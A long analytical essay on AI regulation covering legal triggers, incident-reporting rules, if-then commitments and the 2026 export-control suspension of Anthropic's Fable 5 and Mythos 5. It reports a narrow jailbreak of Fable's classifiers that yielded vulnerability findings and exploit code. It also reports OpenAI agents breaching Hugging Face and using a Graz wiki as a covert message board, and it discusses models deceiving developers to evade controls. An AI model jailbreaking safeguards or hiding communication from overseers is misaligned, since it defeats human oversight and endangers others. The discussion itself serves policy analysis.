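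One worry is that rules favor big companies, because a fixed compliance cost hurts small ones more. A company with thousands of employees can hire ten more lawyers, while a start-up may give up. The worry is reasonable for rules that cover every developer. It is less convincing for rules that cover only frontier models, as California's act does, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford to write a safety report. The worry is more convincing for strict licensing, which could keep new companies from ever reaching the frontier.

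Waiting can entrench large companies as well. *Both eyes open* (2023) points out that governments may not learn what a new AI capability can do until it is well established, when it is very hard to influence who controls the market. But it also notes that a regulator that deters more unsafe behaviour will tend to slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

### The argument from China

In May 2026, Trump gave competition with China as one of his reasons for not signing the order. The argument is roughly that whoever has the best models will gain a military and economic advantage, and that each American rule narrows the country's lead because it slows American companies but doesn't bind Chinese ones. Dangerous models would then be built anyway, perhaps by less careful developers.

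Supporters of AI regulation take seriously the concern that incomplete enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage in a global race. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, accepts that this could happen and adds that nearly every way of reducing AI risk has the same problem.

AI rules differ in how much they would affect the United States' lead over China. A long halt to training would shrink the lead if China didn't halt too. A 30-day review before release would shrink it much less, because the developer can keep training its next model during the review. Rules that require stronger security may even protect the lead, because China also benefits from American progress if its spies can steal a model's weights. Karnofsky regards stronger security against foreign intelligence services as a major goal of AI safety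 commitments.

China also regulates its AI developers. According to a comparison by Casper and colleagues, by February 2025 China required companies to register models and label AI-generated content, and it had protections for whistleblowers. The United States had enacted none of these measures nationally. This is only weak evidence that China would restrain a model with military uses, because its rules on generative AI largely concern public opinion and its government can both impose and relax rules quickly.

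The argument also assumes that a dangerous model mainly threatens the countries that don't have it. That is plausible for a cyberweapon under firm control, but much less so for a model that criminals can jailbreak or that its own developer can't control, since the country that builds such a model may well be the first to suffer. If losing control is the main danger, building the model first is not much of an advantage.

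### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements affect the decision. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose an AI system has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and the danger, if real, would cause a harm of 1,000. A government can act now, which costs 50 and removes the harm completely, or it can wait, which costs nothing at first and reveals whether the danger is real. If it is real, late action costs 200 and works half the time, so the expected loss is 200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700.

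Acting now therefore means a certain loss of 50, and waiting means an average loss of 700*p*. Acting now is better when *p* is greater than 50/700, or about 7%, so a government could be right to act even if it thinks the danger is very probably imaginary.

The threshold is much higher if late action is more reliable. If it works 90% of the time, the expected loss when the danger is real falls to 200 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 300, which puts the threshold at 50/300, or about 17%.

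Early action can also fail. Suppose it works 80% of the time. If the government gets no second attempt, the expected loss from acting now is 50 + 200*p*. If the government notices the failure and can still take late action, the expected loss is lower. The table gives the probability of danger above which acting now is better.

| Early action | Late action works 50% of the time | Late action works 90% of the time |
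|---|---|---|
| Always works | 7% | 17% |
| Works 80% of the time, no second attempt | 10% | 50% |
| Works 80% of the time, late action still possible | 9% | 21% |

The unreliability of early action matters most when late action works well and the government can't try again. Acting early then makes sense only if the danger is at least as likely as not. This supports Collingridge's preference for decisions that leave other options open.

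The model can also include a reporting rule of the kind that Casper and colleagues want. Suppose the rule costs 5 and prevents no harm by itself, but helps the government prepare, so that late action works 90% of the time instead of 50%. The expected cost is then 5 + 300*p*. The rule is better than waiting without it if *p* is above 1.25%, and better than early action, assuming early action always works, if *p* is below 15%. With these numbers, a low-cost process rule is the best choice for most values of *p* over which reasonable people might disagree.

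Supporters of early action mostly dispute how well waiting works. They doubt that a government can do much once weights are public, or that the warning will come before the harm. If no warning comes in half of the cases where the danger is real, the expected loss from waiting rises from 700 to 850, and the threshold drops below 6%.

Supporters of waiting mostly dispute the cost of acting now. Once they count lost benefits, badly designed rules and ground lost to China, the cost may be 300 instead of 50, which raises the threshold to 43%. If the cost is 700 or more, acting early is never worth it.

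The two camps disagree about *p*. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate it. But a government that declines to estimate *p* still has to choose whether to act, and if it waits, it is behaving as though *p* were below the threshold. People who fear extinction argue instead that averages are a poor guide when one possible outcome would kill everyone.

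### If-then commitments

Deciding on the response now, but basing its timing on the evidence, can avoid some of this dispute. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay its release or further development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the capability a tripwire.

The main example in the Carnegie paper is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The tripwire might be a better than 10% chance that a malicious person with a college education but no special expertise would succeed with the model's help, given about $50,000 and six months. If a model crosses this tripwire, the developer may release it only if even determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the released version, and must store the weights where terrorists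 are highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

People can agree to this commitment whether they expect such a model next year or never. Sceptics give up little beyond the cost of testing. The commitment also gives companies time to prepare the protections, which in the illustrative model makes late action cheaper and more likely to work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies like this by 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

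The weakness of these commitments is that they have no effect unless somebody tests whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal test of the weapons tripwire would give novices a model and see whether they could build and release a real weapon, which is out of the question. Developers therefore use easier substitutes, such as asking the model questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close, and somebody has to decide. Under a voluntary commitment, the company that would lose money from a delay usually makes that decision. It can choose a lenient test, run it late or not run it at all, and it has no obligation to act if it finds nothing.

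Companies can also change their minds as a tripwire approaches. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines tripwires people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since crossed or nearly crossed them, and nobody paused. No company had signed those commitments, so none broke its word, but the exercise suggests that a capability seems less alarming when it arrives gradually. Another LessWrong post, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, welcomes if-then commitments and proposes building them into a treaty under which powerful countries check each other's compliance. One reply is that this means racing to the point of danger and hoping to be able to stop.

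Competition also complicates early commitments. Karnofsky suggests that they could include an escape clause that releases a company if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Few companies might sign without such a clause, but it could end the commitment just when the race is closest.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. In September 2024, he thought governments might be able to turn tested commitments into regulation within about two years. More than two years later, the White House's testing framework is still voluntary, so it doesn't require developers to find out whether their models are over the threshold.

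## Triggers written into law

A legal trigger is a condition in a law that puts a duty or power into effect as soon as it is met. Nobody has to declare a crisis, and developers can't opt out as they can from a voluntary framework. But legislators have to choose something to measure, and nothing they can easily measure tracks danger very closely. The triggers in AI laws are the size of a model or company, the release of a product, harmful incidents, and assessments of risk.

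### Size

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 of them is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A lower threshold of 10^23 helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

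The AI Act uses the computing power used in training as a stand-in for a model's abilities. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls it one of the relevant approximations and says a model's full abilities may be better understood after its release. Its great advantage is that developers know the figure early, because training runs take a lot of planning. They can therefore tell the AI Office in advance, and *Recital 112* gives them at most two weeks to notify the office after a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will.

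A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The second model would face the heavier duties even though the two would be almost equally capable.

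The threshold can also catch too many models. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the threshold was still 10^25 a year after the warning.

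California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

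A developer can stay just below a computing threshold in several ways. It can stop training early, or it can have a large model write training material, known as synthetic data, for a smaller one, which then learns much of what the large model can do with a fraction of the computing. The EU counts the computing used to generate synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data. Neither threshold covers the computing a finished model uses to answer, although a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer.

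The European Commission can place a dangerous model in the systemic-risk class even if it falls below the threshold. California has no equivalent provision. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, which might require another law. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only legislators can make them.

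Revenue is an even rougher measure, because it reflects last year's sales and not what a company is building now. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have no customers. In California it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine if the start-up fails to report.

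### Release

A release trigger imposes a duty when a company offers a model to others. The best-known example is the security assessment and algorithm filing that China's generative AI rules require for influential services offered to the public. Both come before launch, so officials can object while the company can still easily change the product.

The Chinese trigger is based on public reach rather than danger. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model very good at breaking into computers could fall outside the rules if its developer kept it for internal use, while a harmless public chatbot could need a filing.

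American state laws require less at release. In California and New York, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. Because the report can come out with the model, outsiders may have no time to read it before the release. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with its financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details.

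The European code gives officials somewhat more warning. A company that signs it promises to send the AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it.

Triggers tied to a model's release work badly for models that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write code or help with research. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York has a similar rule.

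Developers can also change a released model gradually. California and New York require a new report for a "substantially modified" version, but a large developer's own safety framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. A company that wants to avoid filing a new report could set a high threshold and release several small updates that each fall below it.

### Incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice turns this into deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

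- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final one within 60 days of its resolution. Reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report. A company that hasn't signed the code is still bound by Article 55, but not by the code's deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

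California gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, but 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has the same 24-hour rule and otherwise allows 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, rather than from discovery. They also start if the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so it gains little by putting off its determination.

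The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Both states count the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. They also count harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

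Some alarming events fall outside this definition. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anybody, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft in either state. If a jailbroken model helped someone make a chemical weapon that injured 40 people, the developer could argue that this wasn't a critical safety incident. A cyber intrusion that injures nobody, such as an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, could fall under the European code's five-day deadline. In California, the developer would normally have to report such an intrusion only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage or involved that kind of deception.

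Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company reported on time. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when. Cornelißen cites The Next Web's reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If so, the company may have reported late, depending on when it sent the report and whether the event counted as a serious incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, so the public may not be able to check there either.

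The fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that barely counts as large. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The AI Act's maximum for a model developer is at least €15 million.

### Assessed risk

A trigger based on assessed risk comes closest to what legislators care about, because somebody examines what the model can do. It also depends most on that person's judgement.

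In the EU, the trigger may be the judgement of independent scientists. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for its *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons, and *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled.

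An alert doesn't restrict anything by itself. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission "may" use its enforcement powers, which it can also use without an alert. An alert's main effect is probably to make inaction harder to defend, since officials would be ignoring a written warning from their own experts.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on its harshest measures, which are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, does not repeat that condition. Read literally, it requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, although a court might well expect similar evidence.

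Elsewhere, developers mostly make the judgement themselves. Companies that sign the European code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. In California, large developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and can be fined for breaking their own framework. Companies used to make these if-then commitments voluntarily, and these rules make them partly enforceable. A cautious company therefore faces more legal risk than one that promises little, and a company can avoid setting off its own trigger by choosing a lenient threshold.

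Outside auditors can only partly help with this. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits every year. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but may find no fault with one that never promised the test.

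The audits required by Illinois's frontier AI safety law start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that most of the rest of the act takes effect a year earlier, on 1 January 2027. When the legislature passed the bill, Da Costa reported in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that it gave developers 72 hours to report incidents.

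| Law | Threshold | Main deadlines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations for systemic-risk duties | Notice to the AI Office within 2 weeks of reaching the threshold; incidents "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | Duties in August 2025; enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | January 2026 |
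| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties from $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier models; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Yearly audits; incidents within 72 hours, according to da Costa | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| China, generative AI rules | Public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing before launch | August 2023 |

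### ChatGPT and the AI Act

Once a law is in force, its triggers work without a crisis, but legislators may need an alarming event before they write such a law. By the usual account, lawmakers hurried to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

General-purpose AI was already part of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain why the subject was there. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, had a short article on general-purpose AI in a draft from November 2021, a year before the release. The version it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, would have applied some of the act's requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission.

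In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament publicly promised rules tailored to very powerful AI, and that June the Parliament adopted duties for what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation in November. In December, negotiators agreed on a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, including the training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations. By the test for triggers, ChatGPT is a credible trigger for the strength of these rules, but not for the idea of having them. The act justifies the rules on the grounds that one model can form the basis of many other companies' products.

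The Commission could not enforce the new rules until three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, even though a bill was already under consideration at the time of the release.

California's legislators acted without a comparable shock. In SB 53, they cited hearing testimony and a report on frontier AI that the governor had commissioned as evidence that models were becoming more capable, but they did not cite an accident.

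### The duties that the EU postponed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying another part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. The amended act moved the main start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission said consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges", including delays in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

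No single event seems to have triggered the delay. A fixed start date requires officials as well as companies to be ready, and here the officials weren't. The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, which is a little odd if readiness was the worry. The Commission unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

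### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so it may have seen the requests at first hand. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

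It isn't clear which developers received the requests. According to Mondaq, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the world's most advanced models. The trade news service Agence Europe, which Cornelißen cites, reported that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Both reports may be true, but the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

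The Commission has used its powers against model developers only to ask questions. No fine, restriction or recall under the act had become public by early December 2026. Four months is not long for an EU investigation, but some campaigners wanted a faster start. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

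Acting can also provoke a political backlash. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Most of the developers the AI Office would want to investigate first are American, so any large fine would probably bring a similar reaction.

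### Washington against the states

On 11 December 2025, less than three months after California's governor signed SB 53, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". He argued in the order that fifty sets of state rules would make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reached beyond the state's borders and interfered with commerce between states. He also presented light regulation as necessary for American leadership in AI.

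The first reason is the most persuasive for frontier developers, since they offer the same models in every state. But it is weaker than it sounds, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's law, so a developer can mostly comply with all three by following the strictest version of each rule.

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the president's executive order doesn't override state law by itself and that any challenge to a state law needs further action by agencies or courts. The order works mainly as a threat. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the prospect of lawsuits and lost federal funding as a way to discourage states from passing laws, and notes that the order names disclosure requirements as a target.

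Despite the threat, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but only after the legislature had agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a bargain between Hochul, who had reportedly threatened a veto, and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The order may have strengthened Hochul's bargaining position, but there is little direct evidence that it caused the rewrite.

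Illinois followed with a law on 6 July 2026, almost seven months after the order. The law is stricter than California's in that it requires audits. Da Costa reported that OpenAI supported the bill, although an industry trade group opposed it.

California and New York can also let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, but Congress hasn't passed a law that does.

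## How strong the evidence must be before a model is stopped

The legal triggers in AI statutes mostly lead to paperwork. Officials should have stronger evidence before issuing a stop order, because it takes a working product away from its users. When the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had no published rule about how much evidence it needed, and people have argued since about whether it had enough.

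### Suspicion, credible risk and imminent harm

In law, a standard of proof is the strength of evidence that a decision requires. In arguments about stopping AI models, the lowest standard is suspicion, where somebody has a reason to think a model is dangerous but nobody has checked. Credible risk is a higher standard, which requires evidence that other people can examine and a specific account of how the model could do serious harm, though the harm may never happen. The highest is imminent harm, where serious harm is about to happen unless the government steps in.

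Suppose a researcher tells a regulator that a chatbot gave her instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The regulator now has a suspicion. If government scientists get the same instructions from the chatbot and confirm that they would work, the risk is credible. If the police then find a group buying the equipment listed in the instructions, the harm is imminent.

A stop order is proportionate if the disruption it causes is reasonable given the harm it might prevent, and if no milder measure would be enough. For example, if the danger comes from a chatbot's answers about viruses and the developer can block them the same day, it makes little sense to take the chatbot away from people who use it to write code.

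How much evidence a government needs before stopping a model depends partly on what else it could do to prevent the harm. Suppose a shutdown would cost customers $50 million and prevent an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. If nothing else would prevent the attack, the shutdown is worth its cost once the chance of an attack is above 5%. If a $1 million filter would work just as well, the shutdown is not worth its cost even if the attack is certain.

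An imminence standard considers when the harm will come as well as how bad it would be. It protects companies from officials who exaggerate distant dangers. But a government may not see an AI disaster coming until very late, because a criminal can misuse a model in private. The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the word "imminent." The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk, which is close to a credible risk standard.

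### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, to find and fix software flaws.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like part of a cyberattack. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually still be asking for something harmless. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend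 access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Researchers at Amazon found a more limited one. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company took such concerns to senior officials, and Gizmodo mentions a meeting with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

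Accounts of the next few hours come mostly from unnamed people. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico's report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic said on the day that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which is compatible with both reports.

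Gizmodo reported that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June and had less than 90 minutes to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would need a licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

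The Amazon report is a convincing trigger for the government's action. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the report was the main thing known to have changed by Friday. If the researchers tested the released version, the lag was three days at most. Officials may have been more willing to act against a company the Pentagon was already fighting, but that dispute was months old and can't explain the timing.

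### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered both a French tourist in Chicago and a user in Paris, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking connections from abroad.

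An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Many people also reached the models through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts to a controlled model. Anthropic would have had to know who was using each one. It switched both models off for everybody and left its older models running.

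The short deadline turned a restriction on foreigners into a worldwide recall, though it is unclear whether officials expected this. With more time, Anthropic might have built an identity check and kept serving its American customers. A fair test of proportionality therefore has to include the harm to Americans too.

### What the law required

Secondary accounts disagree about the legal basis, but Mayer Brown's analysis of the letter settles it. Lutnick relied on two provisions:

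- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018**, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations**, which lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that something will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

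"Unacceptable risk" is the closest the order comes to a standard of proof. It sets no minimum probability, and the harm needn't be imminent. That suits export control, where mistakes are hard to undo because shipped items rarely come back. The government's case, as Loveless presents it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical questions later. A trade lawyer told a conference that the department had increasingly been using is-informed letters in this way, to get ahead of its own rules on emerging technologies (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

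The regulation fits the order badly, though, because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

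Using a model also probably does not count as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

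The department's best reply may be that a foreign company could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation, without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished product, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude the finished product. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

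An American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It had employees in Canada who had lost access, and it argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later.

### Two accounts of the evidence

Commerce officials cited national security, but the department disclosed no specific threat. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. This suggests officials did much of the analysis after the order.

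Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could already get from a Chinese company. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

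Anthropic was judging its own product, with a great deal of money at stake. Its first statement, on 12 June, said only that the jailbreak had identified minor flaws. It left out the code showing how to exploit one of them, an important detail that appeared in the company's account of 30 June. Still, the later tests are specific enough for others to repeat. The company also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, had examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

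The comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer the worry, because bypassing Fable's safeguards could expose the abilities of Mythos, while GPT-5.5 had no equivalent abilities to expose. Officials who learned of a gap in Fable's safeguards couldn't tell within hours how wide it was or what a better-funded attacker might obtain through it. That seems to be the best argument for the order, but it supports a short pause for testing, with an end date.

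By the standards above, the government clearly had a suspicion. It arguably had evidence of a credible risk, because experts could check a written report, though the harm that Amazon's researchers demonstrated was small. No public evidence suggests that harm was imminent. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable that had led to a harmful result.

The order does worst on proportionality. Anthropic eventually satisfied the government largely by training a new classifier, which took less than three weeks. Officials could have asked for the classifier while Fable kept running, perhaps with all cybersecurity requests blocked until it was ready. They could also have left Mythos out of the order, since that version never had most of Fable's safeguards and a way around them adds little to its danger.

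The unnamed White House official would presumably answer that they tried asking. But they reportedly asked for Fable's withdrawal, which is gentler than an order only in form. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of the House asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concerns, whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model, and whether other models had the same abilities.

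Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that no developer has perfect safeguards, so recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. That would be true if the department applied such a rule consistently, but nobody knew whether it had one. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those conditions.

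### The terms of Fable's return

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to its own foreign staff and to approved organisations, including their foreign employees. According to Bove, over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if the department cared mainly about who was using the models, because it could vet 100 organisations but not the public. OpenAI's new model was then going only to vetted partners too, and the company's head, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the government picking the customers".

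Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei kept a low profile. This reduced friction in the negotiations, according to people quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

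Anthropic made three promises in return, which Lutnick listed in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement it went further:

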